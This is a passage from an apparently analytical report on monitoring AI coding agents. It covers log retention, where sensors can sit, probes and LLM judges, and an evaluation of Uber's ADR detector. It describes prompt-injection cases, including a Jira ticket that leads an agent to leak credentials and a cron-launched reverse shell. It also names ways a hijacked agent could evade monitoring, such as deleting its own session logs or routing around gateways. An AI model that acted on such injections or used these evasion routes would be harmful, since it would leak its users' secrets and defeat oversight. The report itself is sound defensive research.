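Redaction can also remove information the investigator needs. If the scan deletes a credential, the team knows that one leaked but not which one to replace. A better method is to swap each secret for a label computed with a keyed hash, which depends on both the secret and a key that only the security team holds. The same secret then gets the same label in every record, so the team can follow it from the file to the web request and compare it with a list of the company's live credentials. An ordinary hash would be risky for passwords, because an intruder could hash millions of likely ones and look for a match.

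By contrast, Canale and Soulis designed their Agent Detector never to read content. In the Jira case, it could have shown that the laptop had a coding agent and, from the configuration files, that the agent could reach Jira, but not what the ticket contained or why the agent read the keys.

Each system's choice suits its purpose. An inventory of a company's agents doesn't require session content, and reading it would be hard to justify to employees. To tell whether an agent was following its user's instructions, however, a company has to keep the text, because two sessions can be otherwise identical. Coding tools such as Cursor and Claude Code already save their sessions on the laptop, where ADR reads them, and Agent Detector leaves those files in place. An attacker who takes over the laptop may therefore find the same conversations whichever system the company uses.

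For production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, OpenTelemetry recommends storing content such as tool-call arguments separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. Engineers can then see that a tool call took nine seconds without seeing its arguments, and the security team can open the content when investigating an incident. The company can also delete the content earlier than the spans.

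### How long to keep it

At Uber's scale, storage cost is a weak argument against keeping content. ADR processes over 10,000 sessions a day. If every session had 58,000 tokens of different text, as in the earlier example, and each token took up about four bytes, 13 months of sessions would fill about 0.9 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Saving the full context at every inference would take only about 14 terabytes. Images and large files would raise these figures, but the greater risk of keeping content for a long time is that a thief could steal more of it.

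A short retention period also has drawbacks, mainly for investigating attacks that pass through an agent's memory. Suppose an agent saves a note from a malicious ticket in January, and the note leads to a leak in September. A company that deletes content after 90 days will have the note and the September session, but not the ticket. It could reduce this loss by keeping the source of each note for as long as the note exists, even after deleting the rest of that session.

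Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

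These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant normally falls into neither group, so the Act wouldn't require its owner to keep these logs.

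Where the Act applies, it doesn't specify most of the fields a log must contain. A provider could satisfy Article 12 with logs that contain no prompts, if they were enough to identify risks. The EU's general data protection rules limit logging, since they require a company to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and to delete it when that purpose ends. Uber's 13-month retention period would exceed the Act's six-month minimum, but a European company that copied the policy would have to justify keeping the personal data in its traces for the extra seven months.

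## Where can the sensors sit, and what does each position miss?

Uber gets its records from files that coding tools save on employees' laptops. A company could also collect records inside the agent program, at hooks in its loop, at a proxy on the network, in the operating system, or at the server that runs the model. None of these positions gives access to a whole session, and most depend on a vendor's cooperation.

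The Jira attack is a useful test of each position, and *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes another. An attacker gets a coding agent to write a script and add a line to the crontab, a file that lists commands for a Linux machine to run at set times. An hour later *cron*, the service that reads this file, runs the script, which opens a shell and connects it to the attacker's computer. By then the agent may have exited, and it didn't start the process that does the damage.

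### Code inside the agent

Developers who build their own agent can put monitoring code in it. Frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen supply a ready-made agent loop, and services such as LangSmith and Langfuse collect a record each time the loop calls the model or a tool. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI describe these records.

A sensor here can link an inference to a tool call exactly, because the same program handles both. This is also the best position for recording memory writes and messages between agents, which look like ordinary database or network traffic from outside the program.

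The records cover only what happens inside the framework. In the cron attack, they would contain the request and the tool call that changed the crontab, but not the shell that *cron* opened an hour later. Zheng and colleagues point out that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of monitoring. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the gap with a test in which one process influenced another through a file. The kernel sensor recorded the whole chain, which was missing from the application's own trace.

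Monitoring code inside an agent is also only as trustworthy as the agent, because an attacker who gains control of the process can switch the monitoring off or make it send false records. A company can add such code only to agents whose source it controls, which excludes Cursor. Employees who write their own short agent scripts probably won't add it.

### Hooks

Some vendors let customers attach their own programs to a finished agent through hooks, which Cursor and Claude Code introduced in late 2025, according to Li and colleagues. At set points in the loop, such as before the agent builds a prompt or after the model responds, the agent starts the customer's program as a separate process and passes it the current data as structured text. The program can record the data, change it or signal the agent to stop. Uber uses a hook to check prompts for passwords and keys before they leave the laptop.

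A hook is one of the few positions where a sensor receives data before an action happens. If the product has a hook for shell commands, the sensor would receive a command that edits the crontab in time to block it. But the hook doesn't show what a command does once it starts.

The agent has to wait until the hook returns, so the check must be quick. The slower stage of Uber's detector takes about 30 seconds on average. A developer wouldn't tolerate that delay before each of 28 tool calls, though it is acceptable when the stage runs in the background.

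The vendor decides where the hooks are and can move them in an update. Agents without hooks are not covered. The hook configuration also needs protection, because an agent running under the user's account can usually edit the same files as the user.

### The agent's own log files

The coding agents Cursor, Claude Code and Cline save their sessions on the laptop in small databases or text files. Uber's ADR Sensor reads these stores, matches related entries, and rebuilds each session from the user's prompt to the outcome. It runs once an hour on the company's MacBooks and takes an average of 0.182 seconds per run, or less than five seconds a day.

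A sensor in this position is easy to deploy and needs little cooperation. It works without changing the agent, delaying it or decrypting anything. It can also recover sessions from before it was installed if the tool has kept the files.

The main drawback is delay. With an hourly schedule, the sensor reads a record half an hour after it is written, on average. Li and colleagues found that credentials had often left the company by the time ADR reported them, which was one of their reasons for adding hooks.

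An attacker could also use that hour to remove the evidence. The agent runs with the user's privileges and the user owns the log files, so a hijacked agent with a shell could delete or rewrite its own session log before the next read. Copying each entry as the tool writes it would leave much less time for tampering.

The sensor also needs a separate reader for each product's format. If a vendor changes the format, the reader may find no sessions and report no error. A security team can catch this by checking for laptops where an agent is running but no sessions arrive. The sensor still can't see home-made agents that save no log, or anything that happens after a tool has started another program.

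### A gateway

A gateway is a proxy between the agent and the services it uses. The company configures the agent to send its requests to the gateway, which reads them and forwards them over a new encrypted connection. A model gateway handles traffic to the model provider, and an MCP gateway handles calls to MCP servers.

A model gateway and an MCP gateway produce different records. Each request to a model normally contains the whole context, so in the Jira attack a model gateway could record the developer's question, the ticket, the tool call to read the credentials and, in the next request, the credentials themselves. Some providers store the conversation, in which case the agent may send only the new messages. An MCP gateway would record the ticket when Cursor fetched it, but probably not the developer's question or the file read, because Cursor has its own tools for reading files.

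Li and colleagues considered gateways for ADR but decided against them. They accept that a gateway is easier to build than their sensor, but object that it requires changes to the agent applications, is incompatible with streaming responses, and captures only part of the information. They argue that an MCP gateway could work well only if applications sent the original prompt and the agent's reasoning with each tool call, perhaps in a new MCP field for context and intent.

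They assert these points without measuring them, and some are stronger than others. The first depends on the product, since some products need only a new address in their settings. Streaming, in which the model's answer arrives in small pieces, mostly makes blocking harder. A gateway can forward the pieces and keep a copy, but if it has to approve the whole answer first, the user must wait until the answer is complete. The third point is right about MCP gateways but weaker for model gateways, which get the prompt and the tool results, though they still lack data such as the packages installed on the laptop.

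Li and colleagues reject the MCP gateway as their main source of records, but they list preventing attacks there as future work.

A gateway's main weakness is that it misses traffic that takes another route. A model that runs on the laptop sends nothing through it, and neither does an MCP server that the agent starts as a local process and talks to directly. An agent can also use a shell to contact a website without MCP, as the script in the cron attack does. The company can set its firewall to block direct connections to known model providers, but an agent can still reach them through an unlisted relay. The firewall also won't block connections from a laptop on a home network unless the company routes the laptop's traffic through the office.

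### The operating system

AgentSight, the monitoring tool that Zheng and colleagues built, collects both the model's text and the machine's actions without changing the agent. It uses eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the Linux kernel. The kernel checks each program before loading it and rejects any that might run forever or read memory it shouldn't. AgentSight works in five steps:

1. It attaches probes to *SSL_write* and *SSL_read*, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. An agent passes its request to the first for encryption and gets the decrypted response from the second. The probes can therefore copy prompts and responses as readable text.
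2. Other probes in the kernel record actions, such as starting a program, opening a file or making a connection.
3. A filter in the kernel follows each new process and discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
4. A program outside the kernel reassembles streamed responses and joins them to the actions. It uses process lineage (whether the agent or one of its descendants acted), time (whether the action came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response) and matching arguments (whether a file name, address or command in the response also appears in the system call).
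5. A second language model reads the joined record and judges whether the agent's actions fit its task.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model gave the session a high attack score because the actions didn't fit the stated task.

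This test and the paper's other two are case studies. One detected attack isn't enough to calculate a detection rate, and the paper doesn't report how many harmless sessions would also score high.

The paper says the three signals "definitively establish" which response caused which action, but they can be wrong. Suppose the agent has started a long build in the background when a new response arrives. The build may open hundreds of files in the next half second, and every one passes the lineage and timing tests. Only the arguments can distinguish these events from ones the response caused, and they don't help if the response mentions one of the same files. The signals can also easily miss an action that the response did cause, because a command that waits ten seconds before it acts falls outside the time window.

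In the cron attack, process lineage fails as well as timing, because *cron* isn't a descendant of the agent. Bao and colleagues built AgentLoupe to trace such cases. AgentLoupe numbers each new prompt an agent sends and stores the number in the kernel as a label. Child processes inherit the label. If a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and so does any process that later opens it. In their test of the cron attack, the label passed from the agent to the script, to the process that ran it, and to the network connection, so an analyst could trace the connection back to the original request.

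Another test involved an attack across two sessions. In the first, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into *AGENTS.md*, a file of standing instructions for coding agents. In the second, another agent read the file and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the label on the file.

Bao and colleagues say AgentSight can't follow either attack. Their argument, based on AgentSight's design, is convincing, but they didn't run the two tools side by side on these attacks. Labels can also spread too widely. If an agent writes to a file that many programs read, all of those programs could end up with the agent's label. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and by not letting a label from one session replace one from another. Nobody has measured how many false links remain or how many true ones it misses.

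Both groups measured how much monitoring slowed three tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times, and Bao and colleagues ran similar tasks five times on another machine.

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe, measured by Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
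| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3% is the average of the first column, and two of the three tasks exceeded 3%. Differences of one or two percentage points probably mean little, because the time a model takes to answer varies between runs. For example, AgentLoupe appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster with label tracking switched off.

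Agent-Warden follows processes and files in a similar way but doesn't read the model's text. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%. It can show that a file came from an agent's session, but not what the user asked for. When a child process exits, Agent-Warden links the parent process to whatever the child did. This catches short-lived helpers but also creates some links that don't reflect any real flow of data.

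Reading text at the encryption library has practical limits. The sensor must find the right functions in each agent, and some programs carry their own copy of the library. AgentLoupe keeps only about 128 kilobytes of each captured piece, or roughly 33,000 tokens of English, and marks the rest as missing. If an agent sends a longer context in one piece, AgentLoupe could miss an injected instruction near the end. All three groups tested on Linux, but Uber's agents run on MacBooks, and macOS doesn't support eBPF.

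These tools also depend on an intact kernel, so an attacker with full control of the machine can disable them, as with any EDR sensor. No sensor on the laptop can record what happens inside a remote MCP server or a vendor's agent.

### The inference server

An organisation that runs its own model can record every prompt and output at the server, whichever agent sent the request. It can also monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes for each token while producing its answer.

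At a given layer of the model, each token has a list of several thousand such numbers. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these lists, using examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. The simplest type computes a score

*s* = *b* + (1/*n*) Σⱼ *w* · *x*ⱼ

where *x*ⱼ is the list for token *j*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *w* and *b* are the values learned in training. If *s* exceeds a threshold, the probe raises an alarm. This costs very little because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

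Google DeepMind tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that averaging a probe's scores over all tokens fails on long prompts. Suppose 200 tokens of an attack score +10 each, in a prompt where 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The average is about −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the attack. Google DeepMind selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest one.

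The table compares both types with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that received the same prompts and an instruction to classify them.

| Error | Simple average probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
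| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

In the paper's results table, the selected probe is slightly less accurate than Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a weighted error of 2.64% against 2.04%, but far cheaper. This is a fairer description than the claim in a figure caption of better performance than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe can also work as a first filter. When it classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to the language model, the pair made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

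Kramár and colleagues say this work informed probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from test sets and cover only user inputs, not the model's outputs.

Anthropic uses probes in a similar way, to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes, a probe checks every exchange while the model is writing and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% more computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of deployment. The paper calls this a shadow deployment, which normally means that the system ran on real traffic without affecting the answers, so the 0.05% would be the share it would have refused.

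Both companies are looking for users who misuse a model. A hijacked agent is a different problem, because the user is innocent and the harmful instruction may be a few words in a ticket. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe for hijacking on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The probe read the model's activations just after the agent received a tool result containing an injected instruction, and predicted whether the agent would follow it.

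The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, which means it had a 92% chance of scoring a randomly chosen unsafe run higher than a randomly chosen safe one. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. A high AUROC doesn't rule this out. For example, if 6% of safe runs score higher than every unsafe run and the other 94% score lower than every unsafe run, the AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that allows at most 5% false alarms catches no unsafe runs.

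Gao calls the result under-supported because it rests on fewer than the planned minimum of 40 such cases. A larger model might also do better. But Gao's warning about repeated checks applies to any monitor. If a probe has a 5% false-alarm rate per inference and the errors are independent, a harmless session with 29 inferences has a 1 − 0.95²⁹ = 77% chance of at least one false alarm.

Organisations with their own servers can already run many probes at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 small probes inside vLLM, a common serving program, which kept 97–98% of its normal speed. The probes averaged about 80% accuracy over 24 classification tasks, which may be enough for a first filter but is too low for raising alerts directly.

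Customers of a hosted model can't run probes because the provider returns text but not activations. *DriftNet* (2026) notes that such methods need access to the model's internals while it runs, so they don't work for closed-source agents. A customer could feed the same text to an open model and probe that one, but the probe would read the open model's activations instead of the hosted model's.

How much the customer loses without access to activations depends on what text it has. Gao notes that activations are computed from the input, so in principle they contain no information that isn't in the complete text. They can make a pattern easier to detect, with less computation. A customer with the full context could therefore get the same information from a text classifier, using more computation. But if the provider hides the model's reasoning or part of the system prompt, the activations may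 contain information that the customer can't get any other way.

### The vendor's audit feed

When a vendor hosts the whole agent, the customer relies mainly on whatever log the vendor chooses to supply. In the EchoLeak attack, Copilot retrieved a malicious email and put confidential data into a web address. Of the sources discussed here, only the vendor's log could have recorded those steps. To reveal the attack, it would have had to include the text of the email and of Copilot's answer. A log with only the user's name, the time and the application would have looked normal.

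The customer also depends on the vendor for how soon records arrive and how long they remain available, and usually can't check whether any are missing. The vendor may run its own probes, but these look for breaches of the vendor's rules, and a session in which Copilot sends a company's salary list to a stranger may not break any of those rules.

### The argument over the main control point

Security companies disagree about which of these positions should come first. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026), a July blog post, argues that "only one vantage point", the endpoint, lets defenders observe and control agents' actions in real time. CrowdStrike reasons that tool calls, file operations and new processes happen on the host, mostly out of reach of network controls.

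In September, CrowdStrike (2026) launched Falcon Guardian on this basis. Its existing endpoint sensor detects AI agents on Windows and macOS, and the product links their activity to the sensor's other records. The company says this produces a causal chain from the user's prompt, through the tool call, to every later action on the system.

SentinelOne, which also sells EDR, announced a similar design in October, as reported in Help Net Security's *SentinelOne brings runtime threat detection and response to AI agents*. Its Singularity ADR (Agentic Detection and Response, unrelated to Uber's ADR) puts the user's request, the AI assistant, the MCP server and the resulting process in one graph. SentinelOne says the product also goes "beyond the MCP gateway" to agents hosted by Salesforce, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

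A single graph would save an analyst a lot of work, but neither announcement explains how the product links a particular prompt to a particular process. If it relies on process ancestry and timing, it will make the same kinds of mistakes as AgentSight. Neither company published test results with its announcement.

CrowdStrike's own plans also weaken the claim that the endpoint is the only adequate place for sensors. The company says it will add a gateway for AI traffic to Guardian. In March, Techzine reported that CrowdStrike was extending its AI products to browsers, cloud systems and hosted agents such as those built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The endpoint is the best place to record what a local agent does to a laptop, but it can't be the main control point for an agent that runs elsewhere.

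A gateway's advantages are mostly administrative. A company can set one policy for every agent that uses the gateway, including agents on its own servers, without installing software on each machine. The company also gets the text in one standard form. A gateway works best where the company controls the network and its agents mostly use remote tools. It is a poor fit for coding agents because their most dangerous tool is often a local shell.

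People who favour controls on the platform base their argument on hosted agents, where the customer has only the audit trail, according to Mitiga's Ofer Maor. That argument doesn't apply to a coding agent on a laptop, because a company can collect much better records there itself.

CrowdStrike describes an incident in which an agent with a data-sharing task tried to put sensitive company files in a public file-sharing repository. Which sensor could record the upload depends on how the agent made it and where the agent ran. If it used a shell, an endpoint sensor could record the upload, but an MCP gateway would miss it. If it used a remote MCP server, the gateway would have the clearest record. If it ran on a vendor's servers, the company might have only the audit feed.

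A fair test would expose every type of sensor to the same attacks and harmless tasks. It would include local shells, remote MCP servers, hosted agents, background builds and delayed actions like the cron job. Because the testers would plant the attacks, they could check which steps each sensor recorded and how many of its links between prompts and actions were correct. They should also measure how long each record takes to arrive, and repeat the test after the agents are updated. Bao and colleagues call for part of this, including tests with known causal chains, but no vendor's claim to a complete view has yet been tested this way.

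For now, a company can choose sensor positions based on where its agents run. For coding agents on laptops, the local logs and the existing EDR sensor together cover most of a session, and a hook lets the company act before a command runs. A company that builds its own agents can add code inside them and log at its own inference server. A company that uses hosted agents has reason to check what the audit feed contains before signing the contract, because it can't add a better sensor afterwards.

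| Position | What it records best | What it misses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the agent | Exact links between inferences and tool calls, memory writes, messages between agents | Programs that tools start, and later effects such as the cron job | The agent's developers, and an agent process that nobody has tampered with |
| Hooks | Prompts or commands before they take effect | What a command does once it runs, and agents without hooks | The vendor's choice of hook points, and protected settings |
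| Local log files | Whole sessions, with prompts, tool results and any saved reasoning | Agents that save no log, files deleted before the next read, programs that tools start | Stable file formats, and a short enough interval between reads |
| Gateway | Model traffic with its full context, or calls to remote MCP servers | Local tools and models, direct connections | Agents and networks that send traffic through it |
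| Operating system | Processes, files and connections, with prompts if it can read the text before encryption | Work on remote servers, and the reason for an action if it lacks the text | An intact kernel, access to the encryption functions, correct joins |
| Inference server or vendor's audit feed | Every prompt and output on the company's own server, and activations; for hosted agents, whatever the vendor logs | Actions on the user's machine, and any fields the vendor leaves out | Control of the server, or the vendor's goodwill |

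## How well can the records be turned into alerts?

A company that collects these records must decide which sessions an analyst should read. Uber's employees run more than 10,000 agent sessions a day, so its detector must leave nearly all of them unflagged. A detector's recall is the share of attacks it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Analysts most notice its precision, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real attacks. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, so a detector that does well in a test can still produce mostly false alarms in deployment.

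### Rules, classifiers, baselines and judges

A fixed rule matches a predefined pattern, such as the form of an Amazon key or a connection to a forbidden address. It needs almost no computation, and an analyst can see exactly why it fired. Li and colleagues found that simple checks work well for secrets with a fixed form but fail when detection requires working out what a tool does or what company policy allows.

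Broader rules don't solve this. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, includes a pattern-based detector that caught 86% of rogue sessions but also flagged 78% of harmless ones. Flagging 78% of all sessions at random would have caught about 78% of the rogue ones, so the patterns added very little.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. A small one takes about a millisecond to run, so it suits high volumes. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares one with LLM judges on a related problem, detecting agents that report success on a task they haven't completed. The classifier used word frequencies and decision trees. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, the classifier found 72% of the false successes, while the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13%. The classifier was also more than 3,000 times faster. But half of its flags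 were false alarms, and the paper recommends it only for choosing what to examine further.

That result may not carry over to attacks. A classifier needs many examples that resemble what it will classify, and few companies have recorded many attacks on their own agents.

Baseline detection compares a session with what the agent or user normally does, so it can catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But unusual behaviour is often harmless, so it also raises false alarms. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a simple version, a monitor that flags anyone who sends 60 or more requests a minute. The researchers' own test program set it off by sending about 250 a second, which was abnormal traffic but not an attack. Baselines probably suit a customer-service agent with six tools much better than a coding agent, whose normal work is broad and varies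 from run to run.

An LLM judge reads the trace and decides whether it is suspicious. The judge suits questions about meaning, such as whether a request to summarise a ticket covers reading a password file. In *StepShield*, the judge caught 95.4% of rogue sessions and flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. But it is slow and has to process a lot of text.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests whether a rule-based gate can choose which actions a judge should examine. Without a gate, the judge caught 81.5% of unsafe runs in a public benchmark, with an 11.8% false-positive rate, and used 47,800 tokens per run. An untuned gate saved less than a third of the tokens and cut the share of unsafe runs caught to 37.0%. After an LLM tuned the gate's rules together with the judge's prompt, the system caught 72.8% of unsafe runs, with a 5.9% false-positive rate,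 and used 14,600 tokens per run.

Several systems combine methods in this way, which can make the lightweight methods look more accurate than they are. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), two lightweight layers pass the actions they can't classify to an LLM judge. The paper's accuracy figure for those layers without the judge covers only the traces they classified, which excludes the hardest cases.

Attackers can adapt to any of these methods, for example by rewording an attack until a classifier misses it or by planting text addressed to the judge.

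### How Uber's detector works

The ADR Detector at Uber uses a language model at both of its stages. The first stage, triage, sends every session to GPT-4o with a short prompt. The model looks for phrases typical of prompt injection, requests that involve credentials or permissions, and steps that are harmless alone but risky together. It is instructed to pass anything doubtful to the second stage and to close only sessions that are clearly harmless.

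Sessions that triage passes on go to a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, which works as an agent and can look things up. It has three sources:

- the source code of the MCP tools involved, which shows what a tool really does
- a catalogue of attack techniques, with advice on how to recognise each one
- the company's security policies

The model selects which of these to consult. It might check only the policies for a simple file read, but all three for a file write. In the Jira attack, triage could flag the access to credentials. The second model could then compare the session with the catalogue's entry on prompt injection and check whether company policy allowed an agent to send credentials to an outside address.

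Security analysts wrote some of the catalogue by hand. The rest came from a system called the Explorer, which searches for new attacks before deployment. One agent proposes variations on known attacks, and a second runs them in an isolated environment. The Explorer scores each attack as

*F* = *ε* × *σ* × *τ*^*α*

where *ε* measures how far the attack got, *σ* how natural it looks and *τ* how much damage it could do. Li and colleagues set *α* to 1.2, which gives extra weight to damage. The highest-scoring attacks produce new variations for the next round, and a third agent turns the most useful discoveries into advice for the catalogue.

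Li and colleagues require *ρμ* < 1, where *ρ* is the share of attacks that survive a round and *μ* is the number of variations each survivor produces. The population therefore shrinks from round to round, so the search is sure to end, but it may end before finding the worst attacks.

### Results on ADR-Bench

To test the detector, Li and colleagues built ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks (260 harmless and 42 malicious) that use 133 MCP servers. They adapted some tasks from earlier benchmarks and had GPT-4 write new harmless ones. The malicious tasks cover 17 attack techniques and include breaches of company policy that aren't attacks in the usual sense.

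ADR was compared with three other systems. ALRPHFS matches an agent's behaviour against 301 learned attack patterns and sends unclear cases to Claude Sonnet 4. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check behaviour against 47 security policies. LlamaFirewall, from Meta, combines a classifier for prompts with fixed rules.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 260) | Precision | Cost per task | Average time |
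|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 100% | $0.024 | 18.5 s |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 33% | $0.001 | 9.2 s |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 23% | $0.012 | 9.4 s |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 17% | $0.459 | 93.8 s |

ADR caught the most attacks of the four and was the only one without a false alarm, but it still missed a third of the attacks. It caught all nine that tried to bypass security controls or disrupt operations, but only 13 of the 19 that tried to gain a first foothold and five of the nine that manipulated data or the agent's reasoning. Its overall recall was 67%, but with only 42 attacks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 79%.

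The comparison gave ADR several advantages. Li and colleagues built both the detector and the benchmark, and they adapted the competing systems to run on it. ADR uses a catalogue organised by the same 17 techniques as the malicious tasks. It could also read the tools' source code, while the other systems relied on their own patterns, policies or prompt classifier. The result still has some value, but these advantages could easily account for part of the gap.

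AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection that other researchers built, is a fairer test. Li and colleagues used 93 of its tasks.

| Detector | Attacks caught (of 38) | False alarms (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 37 | 21 |

ADR came first again, though its lead over ALRPHFS is much smaller here. LlamaFirewall caught almost every attack, which suggests it did badly on ADR-Bench partly because many of the attacks there aren't the kind it was designed to catch. ADR's false-positive rate was 5.5%, compared with zero on ADR-Bench, so the rate depends heavily on which harmless tasks the test contains.

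Both of ADR's models are now old. Newer ones might catch more, but they might also raise false alarms where the old ones didn't. Because of this risk, Li and colleagues keep the versions of the models and prompts fixed, and rerun both benchmarks before changing a model or prompt.

### What triage and source code contribute

Li and colleagues also ran ADR-Bench with one part of the detector removed at a time. They report most of these results as rates, but the rates are precise enough to work out the counts. Some of the runs seem to have covered 40 or 41 attacks instead of 42.

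| Version of ADR | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without triage | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without source code | 24 of 42 | 5 |
| Without the attack catalogue | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| Without company policies | 27 of 40 | 0 |

Without source code, the detector caught fewer attacks and raised five false alarms. A tool with an alarming name may do something harmless, and reading the code is the quickest way to find out. The policies made almost no difference. Li and colleagues suggest that most attacks in the benchmark are recognisable without them. Differences of two or three tasks in this table may be due to chance, since the same model can judge the same session differently on another run.

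The most surprising result in the table is that the detector caught about five more attacks without triage, when every task went straight to the second model. Li and colleagues designed triage to let very few attacks through, but it had apparently closed those cases as harmless.

In return, triage saved time and a little money. It settled 40.7% of tasks by itself, in an average of 2.3 seconds, compared with 29.7 seconds for tasks that went on to the second model. Without triage, the average time per task rose from 18.5 to 28.1 seconds and the average cost from $0.024 to $0.031. At 10,000 sessions a day, triage would save about $70 a day, which is very little for a company of Uber's size. Real sessions may be longer and cost more, but the benchmark costs don't support the paper's claim that using a reasoning model on everything is prohibitively expensive.

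False alarms are a better reason to use triage. Two false alarms in 260 tasks would amount to about 77 a day at Uber's volume, and each one takes up an analyst's time. The estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases. Li and colleagues say companies will want different trade-offs and can adjust how readily triage passes sessions on. At Uber, they chose to keep false alarms low.

### What happened in production

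Uber's analysts reviewed the sessions that ADR put in their queue and sorted them into three groups:

| Analysts' label | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| True | 34% |
| True but not malicious | 17% |
| False | 49% |

The middle group came mainly from Uber's own security testers, who had permission to use attack techniques. Most false alerts came from long sessions with a lot of material, such as an agent analysing a large codebase.

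ADR had perfect precision on its benchmark, but about half of its alerts in production were wrong. Li and colleagues give two reasons. First, ADR-Bench covers a broad range of attacks, while in production credential leaks are fairly common and most other attacks are extremely rare. Second, the benchmark scores a final verdict on each task, while the production alert queue includes complicated sessions that ADR passed to a person as a precaution.

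The second reason is only partly convincing, because an analyst still has to read those sessions, whatever the paper calls them. The harmless tasks in the benchmark may also have been too easy, since GPT-4 wrote many of them. Evidently few of them resembled the sessions that confused ADR at Uber.

The 34% is also weak evidence of how well ADR detects hijacked agents, because the most common true alerts were accidental credential exposures. The only attacks that the paper describes ADR catching at Uber were an internal exercise and the emulated Jira attack. ADR's recall in production is unknown, because nobody checked the sessions it didn't flag for missed attacks.

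### If one session a day is malicious

Rare attacks make precision hard to achieve. If a share *q* of sessions is malicious, and the detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then

precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

When *q* is tiny, even a very small *f* produces more false alerts than real ones. Security staff know this problem from EDR and older intrusion detection systems.

ADR raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but the test is too small to show that *f* is zero. By the formula used for clean replays, (1 − *f*)²⁶⁰ falls to 5% when *f* is 1.15%, so at 95% confidence the result is compatible with any rate up to about 1.15%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that upper limit would mean about 115 false alerts daily.

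If one of those 10,000 sessions is malicious and ADR catches 67% of attacks, as it did on the benchmark, it would raise about two real alerts every three days. The next table shows what share of its alerts would be real.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15% | 115 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 40% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 87% |

In the first row, an analyst would have to read about 170 alerts to find one attack. This is the worst case the benchmark allows, and the actual number could be far lower. It is consistent with Uber's 34% rate of true alerts, because those were mostly credential exposures, which are much more common than the attacks in this example.

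For half of the alerts to be real, ADR could raise only one false alarm in about 15,000 harmless sessions. To establish that rate at 95% confidence, a test would need about 45,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Nobody is likely to write that many tasks by hand, but Uber's employees produce that many sessions in five days. Uber could calculate its real false-positive rate by dividing the number of false alerts by the number of harmless sessions. Outsiders can't, because Li and colleagues published the share of alerts in each group but not the total number of alerts.

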